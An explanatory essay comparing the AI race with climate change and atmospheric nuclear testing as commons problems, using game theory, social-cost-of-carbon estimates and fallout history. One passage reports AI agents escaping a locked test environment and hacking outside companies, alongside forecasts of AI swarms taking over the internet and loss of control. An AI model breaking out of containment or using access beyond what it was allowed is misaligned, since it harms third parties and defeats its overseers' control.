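# Climate change and nuclear fallout as commons analogies for the AI race

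## What a commons problem is and why the AI race is called one

In a commons problem, each actor gains from an activity whose harm falls on everyone, so all of them do too much of it. Overfishing is the usual textbook case. Economists and political scientists have applied the same analysis to greenhouse gas emissions, the open-air nuclear tests of the 1950s and early 1960s, and the overuse of antibiotics. In the 2020s, philosophers, AI researchers and journalists extended it to the companies and states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence.

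If the AI race is a commons problem, it can end badly even if no one is reckless or badly informed. Kinder or wiser leaders would face the same incentives, so replacing the people in charge would change little unless the incentives changed too.

### Hardin's pasture

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not count. A factory that pollutes a river pays for its coal and workers but not for the dead fish downstream. A free rider is an actor that benefits from others' restraint or contributions without holding back or contributing itself. The philosopher Tim Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, gives the example of a city subway. Everyone benefits from having one, but each resident does best by dodging the fare while the rest pay, and if every resident reasons that way, the city has no subway.

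The ecologist Garrett Hardin combined these ideas in "The Tragedy of the Commons", an essay published in *Science* in 1968. He asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the grass runs out. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin wrote. His main subject was population growth, but the essay opens with the nuclear arms race and extends the pasture example to pollution, where people put something, such as radioactive waste, into a commons instead of taking something out. Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience. He wanted either private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and enforceable limits.

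Suppose, as with the pasture, that each of N equal actors can do something that brings them a gain g and causes a total harm h, spread evenly across the group. Each actor bears only h/N of the harm from their own act, so they benefit from it whenever g is greater than h/N. The group as a whole loses whenever g is less than h. A commons problem exists when both conditions hold, which means g is between h/N and h.

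Suppose N = 10, g = 3 and h = 10. An actor who goes ahead gains 3 and bears 1 of the 10 units of harm, for a net gain of 2. The other nine lose 1 each, so the externality is 9. If all ten go ahead, each gains 3 and bears 10 units of harm, for a net loss of 7. If all ten hold back, each ends at zero. But an actor who holds back while the other nine go ahead loses 9, which is worse than the 7 it would lose by going ahead too.

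Whether actors hold back depends on how many people share the harm, including those who don't cause it. With the same g and h but only three actors sharing the harm, each would bear 3.33 of the harm it caused, more than its gain of 3, and would hold back out of self-interest. With four, each would bear only 2.5 and would no longer hold back. One actor among nine bystanders would overdo the activity just as readily as one among ten actors. A race with only a few competitors can therefore still be a commons problem if it also endangers people outside the race.

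### Temptation and distrust

Game theorists call the two-actor version the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The formula above produces a prisoner's dilemma if N = 2, g = 3 and h = 4. The stag hunt looks similar but has a different solution. It is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only together, though any of them could leave to hunt a hare alone. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate, so the obstacle is a lack of trust rather than a temptation to defect.

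| What A and B do | A's result in a prisoner's dilemma | A's result in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| A goes ahead, B holds back | +1 | −1 |
| A holds back, B goes ahead | −2 | −2 |
| Both go ahead | −1 | −1 |

The two games differ only in the payoff for going ahead while the other side holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is +1, so A does better by going ahead whether B holds back (+1 against 0) or not (−1 against −2). Neither a promise from B nor an inspector who can watch but not punish would change A's decision. If the +1 is changed to −1, A does better by holding back as long as B does. A then needs only good reason to believe that B will hold back, and an inspector may be enough to provide it. Anyone who calls a real contest a prisoner's dilemma is therefore claiming that a side would go ahead even if it could count on its rival to hold back.

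### Ostrom's correction

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who, unlike Hardin's herdsmen, talked, monitored one another and held meetings. Early in her career she studied a coastal groundwater basin in California where public and private water producers were pumping so much that seawater had begun to seep in. The producers met monthly in an association, fought in court and eventually asked the legislature and the voters for a special district to replenish the basin. She later compared large numbers of cases, from irrigation systems in Nepal to forests and fisheries. In laboratory experiments, isolated and anonymous players overharvested a shared resource, much as Hardin would have expected. When they were allowed to talk, they took less and earned more in total, even though they could not bind one another to agreements. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2009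 economics award, which she shared with Oliver Williamson, credits her with evidence on the rules and enforcement that user associations apply to common pools.

Ostrom did not find that commons look after themselves. She found that long-lasting arrangements tended to share certain features, and she drew up eight of them. The first four appear in the table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*:

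- Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
- What a user may take fits local conditions and the labour, materials or money that the user puts in.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors check both the state of the resource and the behaviour of its users, and answer at least partly to those users.

The other four are penalties that start mild and increase with repeated offences, cheap local ways to settle disputes, outside governments that respect the users' right to organise, and, for large resources, nested layers of organisation.

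Most of this evidence comes from local commons, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, where users can watch one another. Ostrom counted the global atmosphere as a common pool too, but its users can't inspect its boundary and don't share a community that could shame them for overusing it. Her work shows that ruin isn't inevitable, but it gives less reason to expect that a commons the size of the planet will be preserved.

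### The AI race in late 2026

An AI race is a competition among labs or states in which each speeds up development to avoid being overtaken. The leading American competitors are frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable AI models), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Of their rivals, Washington worries most about Chinese developers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), US labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, since its open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) are catching up.

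Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described a handful of AI companies racing for market share and investors' money. Anthropic, which Karpf judged to be winning, was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The stakes extend well beyond the labs' own shareholders. In July, Axios attributed about 40% of the stock market to the "AI narrative". Governments have a strategic motive, which is to avoid depending on a rival's technology.

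Some of the hoped-for gains would reach everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, delay would also harm people, most of them outside the labs. The simple arithmetic leaves this out because it assigns all of g to the actor.

Amodei also listed risks, including loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and argued that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes them more acute. His essay gave much weight to an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its own AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar failings could take over the whole internet,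 at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Bryant (2026) reported in *The Perfect Apocalypse* that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

These pieces of evidence differ in strength. The July break-in was a clear externality, since one company ran the test and other companies got hacked, but it did little damage. The catastrophe that would make the race a commons problem on the scale of climate change is still a forecast, and informed people disagree widely about its odds.

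### Who drew the comparison

The phrase "AI commons" entered the literature in connection with a narrower problem than the AI race, which is whether AI researchers will comply with voluntary ethics guidelines. Earlier surveys had counted at least 84 of these guidelines. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021), whose title is borrowed from Hardin, models each researcher in a group as able to follow a guideline by giving up a fraction c of what they start with. If too few comply, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m. A researcher therefore benefits from complying only if their compliance gives the group enough compliers and r times m is greater than c. Otherwise, the researcher does better by ignoring the guideline.

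In LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, researchers were more likely to comply when groups were small, complying required little sacrifice, and they strongly believed that failure would hurt them. For some parameter values the model behaves like a prisoner's dilemma, and for others it has a second stable state in which a share of the researchers keep complying. These results don't concern speed or being overtaken, so the paper only weakly supports claims about the race. LaCroix and Mohseni were also wary of borrowing conclusions from other scholars' similar models of climate change and nuclear proliferation. A footnote calls it "hardly obvious" that those situations resemble AI closely enough for the conclusions to carry over wholesale.

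In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking labs to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Juvshik replied that good intentions would not be enough, because a company that paused would fall behind competitors that would later benefit from the safer technology its caution had helped produce. Juvshik called climate change "a particularly close parallel", because neither AI risks nor greenhouse gases stay in the country they come from. The United States and India could free-ride on emissions cuts by the European Union and China, just as China and Japan could free-ride on US regulation of AI.

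The subway comparison fits caution better than it fits AI. Juvshik treats AI itself as a public good, but a company can refuse to sell access to its model, just as a subway can lock its gates. If caution prevents a catastrophe, nobody can exclude free riders from the benefit. Labs also have a motive that free riders on the subway don't. A country that keeps emitting saves money, whereas a lab that keeps training may capture the market.

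Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used the arms race as his analogy instead. "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) argues that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI systems with selfish traits. Later that year, in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside named the AI race as one of four main sources of catastrophe. They compared it to the nuclear build-up of the Cold War, where joining the race could serve each side's short-term interest and still leave humanity worse off.

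By the summer of 2026, the competitors were describing their own position similarly. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing down. In a passage quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, they wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but whoever slows alone risks defeat.

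That description fits a stag hunt equally well, because in both games joint restraint beats a joint race, and the worst result for a player is to hold back alone. Neither the signatories' sentence nor Axios's explanation shows what a lab would do if it could be sure the others had slowed. The signatures are some evidence that many people inside the labs would slow as well, though signing is much easier than slowing. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

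More comparisons with climate change appeared that autumn, most of them looser than Juvshik's. In *Is AI digital coal?*, the futurist Alex Steffen (2026) asked whether climate foresight could guide people through "the AI crisis". Chico Harlan's article in The Star, *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), carried the summary "Both are human-caused, both are frightening". Oren Cass of *Commonplace* magazine made a more sceptical comparison in an essay whose opening Welborn (2026) reposted in *How to Worry About AI*. The alarm about AI reminded Cass of 2015, the year of the Paris climate conference, down to the papal encyclical and the untrustworthy Chinese government. He accepted that both risks are real and expected people to muddle through both.

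Cass was comparing public moods, and similar moods are not evidence that the incentives match. Two dangers can be equally frightening even if only one is a commons problem. An asteroid heading for Earth, for example, would threaten everyone, but nobody would profit from bringing it closer.

Testing the analogy means asking the same questions about each case. Who gains from the activity, and do they still gain when rivals do it too? Whom does it harm, and how much of the harm falls on those who cause it? Does the harm build up a little with every act, or arrive all at once? What, if anything, has restrained the activity?

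## Greenhouse gas emissions

A power company that burns coal keeps the money from the electricity, but the carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two. A tonne emitted in Ohio therefore warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne emitted in Dhaka. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026) calls emissions from different countries "perfect substitutes".

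Carbon dioxide is also a stock pollutant, meaning it builds up faster than nature removes it. The harm in any year depends on the accumulated stock and hardly at all on that year's emissions. Warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so steady emissions raise temperatures steadily, and the rise ends only when net emissions fall to about zero.

Much of the harm from greenhouse gas emissions comes long after the benefit. According to Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026), the environmental economist Marshall Burke and colleagues estimated that emissions from the oil Saudi Aramco produced between 1988 and 2015 caused $3 trillion of damage by 2020, and would cause $64 trillion by the end of the century if the gas stays in the air. Removing a tonne of the gas 25 years after it is emitted prevents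 only about half of its damage. Hardin's herdsmen shared the pasture with the people they were harming, but many of the people whom today's emissions will harm aren't born yet and can't bargain.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the value, in today's money, of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A country's national or domestic cost of carbon is the part of that cost that falls on it, and a government that cared only about its own residents would count only this part. In the notation of the pasture example, the social cost is h and the domestic cost corresponds to h/N, except that countries don't bear equal shares.

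To estimate these costs, economists run a model of the world economy and climate twice, with and without an extra tonne of emissions. They convert the extra warming into lost income, then discount future losses to a present value. These last two steps cause most of the disagreement between estimates. *National social cost of carbon* (Hwang and Tol, 2025) estimates a world total of $8.40 a tonne when future welfare is discounted by 3% a year, and $33.50 at 1%. Those totals use the paper's own damage estimates, made sector by sector, from farming to malaria. With simpler damage formulas from other economists, the total ranged from $1.10 to $189.20.

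Official figures have varied just as widely. The first Trump administration valued the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at between $1 and $7, and the Biden administration valued it at $190, according to Temple Law's *Market Failures*. Part of the gap arose because the Trump administration used a higher discount rate. It also counted only the harm inside the United States, as Agarwala and Tol point out, which is how a free rider would calculate it. In Trump's second term, the White House told federal agencies to ignore the social cost of carbon unless a statute requires them to consider it.

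Economists first divided the total among individual countries in 2018. The table compares those estimates with newer ones, including two sets by the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig. In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (2025), they calculated the American and European shares by a conventional method and a new one of their own. The conventional world total comes from their companion article, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2026).

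| Estimate | World cost of one tonne | US share | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country-level estimates (2018) | $417 | $48 (11%) | India $86 (21%), China $24 (6%) |
| Hwang and Tol | $8.40 | $1.20 (14%) | China $3.90 (46%), Russia $1.80 (21%), India below zero |
| Bilal and Känzig, conventional method | $149 | $22 (15%) | EU $28 (19%) |
| Bilal and Känzig, new method | $1,367 | $226 (17%) | EU $216 (16%) |

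The estimates of worldwide damage differ by a factor of more than 160, but the US share is between 11% and 17% in all of them. Under any of these estimates, a US government that counts only domestic harm leaves out more than four-fifths of the damage.

The shares of China and India are much less settled. India suffers most in the 2018 estimates, but benefits slightly in Hwang and Tol's model because extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow. China's share is 46% in that model and about 12% in Agarwala and Tol's. Agarwala and Tol argue that the damage model behind the 2018 estimates overstates harm in hot countries and understates it in cold ones. Their own world total is low, mainly because they assume that countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer.

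If every country followed only its own interest and charged its emitters just for the harm done at home, the charges would cover roughly 5% of the worldwide harm, according to the 2018 estimates.

The United States' share is larger when past damage is counted instead of future damage. Burke and colleagues found that US emissions since 1990 had done more than $10 trillion of damage, nearly $3 trillion of it inside the country. BBC Science Focus' *The US is now paying more than any other country* reported that, on the same estimates, the United States had suffered $16.2 trillion of climate damage in total, more than any other country and more than it had caused. Losses this large are a good reason for the United States to want a treaty, but a weaker reason to cut emissions alone, because its own emissions caused less than a fifth of them.

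### One tonne

Bilal and Känzig put the average cost of avoiding one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions at $80. If an American power company emits that tonne instead, the country saves $80. By the conventional method, the emission causes $22 of damage to the United States and $149 to the world as a whole.

The United States therefore gains $80 − $22 = $58 by emitting. Everyone else loses $149 − $22 = $127, and the world loses $149 − $80 = $69. Since $80 lies between $22 and $149, both conditions for a commons problem hold. A country would emit this tonne even if it believed every figure and trusted every other country to cut.

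The $80 is an average. On the cost curve that Bilal and Känzig used, some clean electricity and transport already costs nothing extra, while capturing carbon dioxide from the air costs more than $240 a tonne. They calculated that the United States would do best to decarbonise 23% of its economy by 2050 even if climate change did no harm. Including the conventional estimate of harm to the United States raises that to only 30%.

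### If the harm is larger

Bilal and Känzig's new method gives a different estimate of the economic cost of warming. They looked for periods when the whole world was unexpectedly warm or cool, for instance because of El Niño or a volcanic eruption, and tracked incomes over the following decade. Six years after an unexpected 1°C rise in global temperature, world income per person was 14% lower than it would otherwise have been, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 22%. They estimate that a permanent 1°C of warming would reduce income per person by more than 20%.

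Earlier studies, which used each country's own temperature, found losses of 1% to 3%. Bilal and Känzig think those studies missed most of the damage. Droughts, storms and extreme rainfall depend on the temperature of the whole planet, especially its oceans, and comparing countries with one another cancels out anything that affects them all at once.

On these figures, each tonne emitted costs the United States $226, while avoiding a tonne costs $80. The country would therefore do best to decarbonise 86% of its economy, whatever other countries did. For the European Union, the best level would be 84%, but this estimate is rougher because Bilal and Känzig had to use the American cost curve.

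One reason for caution is that the method extrapolates from small, brief swings in temperature to large, lasting ones. The 95% confidence interval for the world cost is also wide, running from $399 to $2,015. The method further implies that world income per person would be more than 20% higher today if no warming had occurred since 1960, a loss so large that one might expect people to have noticed it. Bilal and Känzig reply that the loss came in small annual steps that ordinary economic fluctuations concealed. The EDHEC Climate Institute accepts that the method could reveal common shocks that country-level studies overlook, but objects that it obscures the differences between places. The conventional estimate is also uncertain. When Bilal and Känzig reproduced it, their figure of $149 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

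Even under the high estimate, emissions remain a commons problem. The world would gain from avoiding any tonne that costs less than $1,367 to avoid, but the United States acting alone would gain only if the cost were below $226. For a country that bore 1% of the harm, the limit would be about $14.

If Bilal and Känzig are right, free riding can't fully explain why the United States hasn't cut its emissions more. A government can also fail to act in its own country's interest, particularly when the costs fall on certain firms and workers now and the benefits reach everyone later.

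### Carbon leakage

The calculations so far leave out carbon leakage, which is the rise in emissions elsewhere caused by one country's cuts. Bourany and Rosenthal-Kay (2025) describe two ways it happens when a single country taxes carbon. The country buys less oil and gas, so world prices fall and other countries burn more. Its exports also become more expensive to make, so production shifts to places without the tax.

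Suppose, for illustration, that other countries emit 20 more tonnes for every 100 that the first country cuts. The atmosphere then receives only 80 tonnes less, so the cost of each tonne of net reduction rises from $80 to $100, and the domestic benefit per tonne cut at home falls from $22 to $17.60. This leakage makes restraint more expensive and less useful, and it gives the country's manufacturers a strong argument against restraint. A charge on the carbon content of imports can reduce the shift in production, but it does little about cheaper fuel abroad.

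Some national emissions cuts lead to further cuts abroad. A country that subsidises solar panels while they are still expensive helps to lower their price for every later buyer. Germany did this in the 2000s, and Chinese manufacturers then expanded to meet the demand. Making clean energy cheaper can therefore reduce emissions in other countries. Emissions abroad tend to rise, an effect called carbon leakage, when a policy only makes polluting energy more expensive at home.

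### Kyoto and Paris

In 1992, governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which committed them to preventing dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added limits only for industrialised countries, which were to bring their emissions an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets, on the grounds that rich countries had emitted most of the greenhouse gases that had accumulated in the atmosphere.

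Months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol, but the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it, then overshot its target by a wide margin and announced its withdrawal in 2011. The rules required a country that missed its target to make a larger cut in the next period, but a country could easily avoid this by leaving. While China's emissions nearly tripled, most of the countries that stayed in the protocol met their targets, some by buying credits and some because Soviet-era industry had collapsed.

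The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave up binding targets in exchange for near-universal membership. Almost 200 countries agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country sets its own pledge, renews it every five years and reports on its progress, but faces no penalty for falling short.

A country that sets its own target can promise what it would have done anyway. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) thinks many have, and says that countries on track to meet their pledges typically chose targets much weaker than current trends would deliver. China, the largest emitter, promised in 2025 to cut emissions by 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035. Analysts told RTÉ that the country tends to set modest targets and beat them. Beating such a target helps the climate but is little evidence that a country sacrificed anything for the common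 good.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention. Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990* reported that his administration also plans to stop contributing to international climate funds, which it says place an unfair burden on the United States.

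The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in 2025 that the American withdrawal and related policies would add about 0.1°C to global warming. According to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, the US government asked UNEP to remove US data from that year's report. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, called this "obviously impossible", because there is only one planet.

### Emissions and warming in 2026

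On 2 September 2026, UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*, which Al-Monitor (2026) described as the first assessment by a UN agency to state unambiguously that the world will miss the 1.5°C target. UNEP expects temperatures to pass that level within the next few years. "Overshoot" means passing it, peaking and then cooling back below it, ideally by 2100. Even under an optimistic reading of existing pledges, warming would peak at 1.8°C, according to Climate Centre's *UN urges faster action* (2026). Lowering temperatures again would require people to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit, according to WRI's *Statement* (2026). Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, meaning that it accumulates, so ending emissions would stop most of the further rise in temperature but wouldn't undo the damage.

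UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report followed in October. Its main figures appear in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a post on an environmental blog:

- The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, with other gases converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.
- Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100.
- The lowest overshoot that UNEP still considers possible would require a 45% cut from 2025 levels by 2035.
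- The new national pledges, if countries carried them out in full, would deliver a cut of 11% to 15%.

Total emissions were slightly lower in 2025 than the year before, but Rogelj warned against celebrating. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels kept rising, and the overall fall came from land use, where estimates are highly uncertain and fluctuate from year to year. Every five years of emissions at the present level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

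The sociologist Dana Fisher read the September report as an official admission that the Paris Agreement has failed. In *On Overshoot and Democratizing AI*, Fisher (2026) called the agreement a "failing regime" that people could now stop trying to revive. Andersen disagreed, telling reporters that 1.5°C was still the goal but the world would have to approach it from above (PBS).

Fisher is right about the target, but there has still been progress. Since 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecast. UNEP also cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. It is harder to tell how much of this progress the Paris Agreement caused, because solar panels became cheap enough for countries to buy them even if they didn't care about the climate.

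### Emitters and labs

An AI lab, like a country, would bear only a fraction of the harm it might cause. On Bilal and Känzig's larger estimates of climate damage, a country's share is enough to make substantial emissions cuts worthwhile even without an agreement. In principle, a lab that expected a bad enough catastrophe could also conclude that restraint was in its own interest.

Leakage may undermine a lab's restraint more than a country's emissions cuts, though. If a lab stops training its largest models, its rivals can hire its researchers, rent its unused computing power and serve its customers. In the illustration above, a country that cuts 100 tonnes still keeps 80 out of the air, but a lab that stops may barely reduce the danger if a rival builds an equally dangerous system a few months later. The US Senate's objection to Kyoto also resembles the argument American labs and officials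 now make against slowing down alone, including the fear of giving China an advantage.

In other respects, climate change looks harder to solve than the AI race. Emissions come from nearly 200 countries and billions of people, whereas only a few companies build the most capable AI models. A small group can negotiate in one room, and each member can see that its own choice matters.

Emissions are much easier to measure than the risks from AI, however. Governments know roughly how much coal, oil and gas their economies burn, and how much carbon each fuel contains. Since every tonne does the same harm, a treaty can set limits in tonnes. The risks from AI have no such unit. Regulators can count the chips in a data centre, but two models that took the same amount of computing to train may pose very different risks.

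Emitters also have substitutes for fossil fuels. Each fall in the price of solar panels and batteries reduces what a country saves by burning fuel, and once the saving drops below the country's own share of the harm, that commons problem disappears. Labs would need an equivalent, a safer way of building AI that is at least as cheap and produces systems that are at least as capable. Without one, caution still puts a lab at a disadvantage to less cautious rivals.

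The biggest difference from the AI race is that a country gains no advantage by emitting before others do, whereas an AI lab that waits a year may lose its market. A Polish power station gets the same heat from its coal whether or not Germany burned its own coal earlier, and a country that puts off burning a tonne until next year still gets the energy.

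## Atmospheric nuclear testing

A nuclear test was most valuable to a government when its rivals had not yet run one like it. The explosion showed whether a new bomb worked, and each side used that knowledge to get ahead or catch up. Testing was therefore competitive in a way that burning coal is not. Each explosion also threw radioactive material into the air, and this fallout later settled on land, water and food, often in countries that had no nuclear weapons. In 1963 the three leading nuclear powers agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

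The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China set off 543 atmospheric nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1980, including those at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This count comes from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. The explosions released as much energy as 440 million tonnes of TNT (440 megatons), and 25 of them account for almost two-thirds of that.

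### From the fireball to the milk

A nuclear bomb gets some or all of its energy from fission, which splits heavy atoms into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. The fireball vaporises these fission products and carries them upward. If the fireball touches the ground, it also picks up soil or coral, and at least half of the debris falls near the site or within a few thousand kilometres downwind. A bomb that explodes high enough leaves almost no local fallout. UNSCEAR puts the minimum height for this at 55 × Y^0.4 metres, where Y is the bomb's yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. For a one-megaton bomb, that is about 870 metres.

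Some debris from atmospheric tests spread far beyond the test site. Small bombs left most of it in the lower atmosphere, where rain washed it out within weeks. Large bombs pushed it into the stratosphere, and it stayed in the air for a little over a year on average. Most tests took place in the northern hemisphere, so between 1953 and 1965 about five times as much long-lived fallout landed there as in the south. The heaviest deposits were in the temperate latitudes.

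Two fission products caused particular concern because they reached people through milk:

- Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it does most of its harm quickly and fairly close to the test. It lands on grass, cows eat the grass, and people who drink the milk concentrate the iodine in their thyroid glands. Children get the largest doses because their thyroids are small.
- Strontium-90 has a half-life of 29 years, long enough to circle the world in the stratosphere and still be dangerous when it lands. The body treats it like calcium and stores it in bones and teeth.

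The US National Cancer Institute estimated the doses of radioactive iodine that people in every US county received from the Nevada tests. The average American's thyroid received 20 milligrays, a measure of absorbed energy, and people near the site received up to 100. In a separate study of 3,545 people who lived nearby, five had received more than 3,000 milligrays, and all five drank milk from a family goat. The institute later estimated that the Nevada iodine would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, most of which doctors can cure.

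The worldwide average annual dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that adjusts for how much damage the radiation does to the body. Natural radiation gives people about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so fallout added about 5% that year. By the 1990s the annual dose from fallout had dropped below 0.006 millisieverts.

### Counting the deaths

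A 5% increase in background radiation is too small for doctors to trace any one person's cancer to it. Estimates of the death toll therefore depend on the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that no dose is safe and that risk rises in proportion to dose. A common estimate is that each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) adds a 5% chance of fatal cancer.

On that assumption, the 1963 dose alone will have killed about 18,000 people (0.00011 sieverts × 3.2 billion people × 0.05). The total for all years depends on how far into the future one counts. UNSCEAR added up the average doses for all time and got 3.5 millisieverts per person, much of it from carbon-14, which has a half-life of 5,730 years. That dose would mean about 560,000 deaths if the world's population had stayed at 3.2 billion, or 1.4 million with a population of 8 billion.

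Other estimates are higher. In 1991, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, estimated the eventual death toll at 2.4 million. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, calculated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the air would result in about 10,000 victims over the following millennia. At that rate, 440 megatons would result in 4.4 million victims.

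If small doses do no harm, however, the number of deaths is close to zero except among people who lived near the test sites. Radiation-protection bodies use the no-threshold model because it is cautious and fits the evidence from higher doses. Nobody has observed the deaths it predicts from worldwide fallout or could have named the victims, which made the deaths easy for a government to ignore.

Most of the people harmed by fallout from a nuclear test lived outside the country that ran it. Americans made up about 6% of the world's population in 1960, but they lived in latitudes with above-average fallout, so they bore perhaps a tenth of the harm from a large Pacific test. That is close to the American share of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

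### Norwegian children and American counties

Economists have tried to measure the harm without assuming how dangerous a small dose is. They compare people who received more fallout with otherwise similar people who received less.

Black, Bütikofer and colleagues (2019), in *This Is Only a Test?*, studied Norwegians who were in the womb in the 1950s and early 1960s. Norwegian defence researchers had recorded how much fallout reached different parts of the country. Men who had been more exposed in the third and fourth months after conception had lower IQ scores, and more exposed men and women both got less schooling and earned less. The results held when the economists compared siblings, so differences between families are an unlikely explanation. Black and colleagues also point out that few Norwegians knew about fallout at the time, so worry about it probably wasn't the cause.

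The timing fits evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where survivors exposed in the womb were most vulnerable to brain damage at about the same stage of pregnancy. More surprisingly, the children of the exposed Norwegians also had lower scores. Norway had no nuclear weapons and ran no tests, so Norwegians were harmed without any direct gain.

The economist Keith Meyers's *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (2019) compared death rates in US counties that received different amounts of Nevada fallout. Natural Awakenings Tucson's *Poisoned Pastures* (2019) reported the result as 340,000 to 690,000 American deaths between 1951 and 1973, with higher death rates in the Midwest and Northeast, far from the test site. In a 2021 draft, Meyers still put the toll in the hundreds of thousands. His *In the Shadow of the Mushroom Cloud* (2019) uses the same approach to study farms hundreds of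 miles from the site. An earlier draft describes damage to farming and how farmers adjusted.

Estimates based on dose are far lower. *Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout*, a study for the US government, estimated that Americans received a total of 66,000 person-sieverts from five radioactive substances inside their bodies. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that would mean about 3,300 deaths. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a group critical of the nuclear industry, attributed more than 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans to worldwide atmospheric testing, in a release cited by Encyclopedia.com's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*.

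Meyers's lowest figure is more than 20 times that, for Nevada alone. Meyers counted deaths from all causes, not just cancer, but that probably can't explain the whole gap. Either small doses are much more dangerous than the standard model assumes, or the counties with more fallout differed in some other way that raised their death rates. For example, rain brings down fallout, and rainy counties differ from dry ones in many ways. The lower figures are safer to rely on until other researchers reproduce the higher ones.

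The Nevada tests also fit the commons pattern less well than the Pacific ones. Much of their fallout landed on Americans, so a government that gave full weight to its own citizens' health would have had good reason to test somewhere else.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and the fallout injured people whom newspapers could name. The test, called Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons, 2.5 times the 6 megatons its planners expected, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). It was the largest explosion the United States ever set off. The usual explanation is that the designers expected only one form of lithium in the fuel to react, and the more common form reacted too, though the US government still keeps the details secret. Their error was much less serious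 than the outcome some wartime physicists had feared, which was that a bomb might ignite the whole atmosphere.

The fireball tore up the coral reef, which fell as radioactive ash on inhabited islands to the east. American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but did not evacuate Rongelap, about 110 miles away, until two days after the test. By then, people on Rongelap had received an average of 1.9 sieverts, enough to cause radiation sickness. UNSCEAR puts the average thyroid dose for one-year-olds there at 52 grays, 2,600 times the US average from the Nevada tests.

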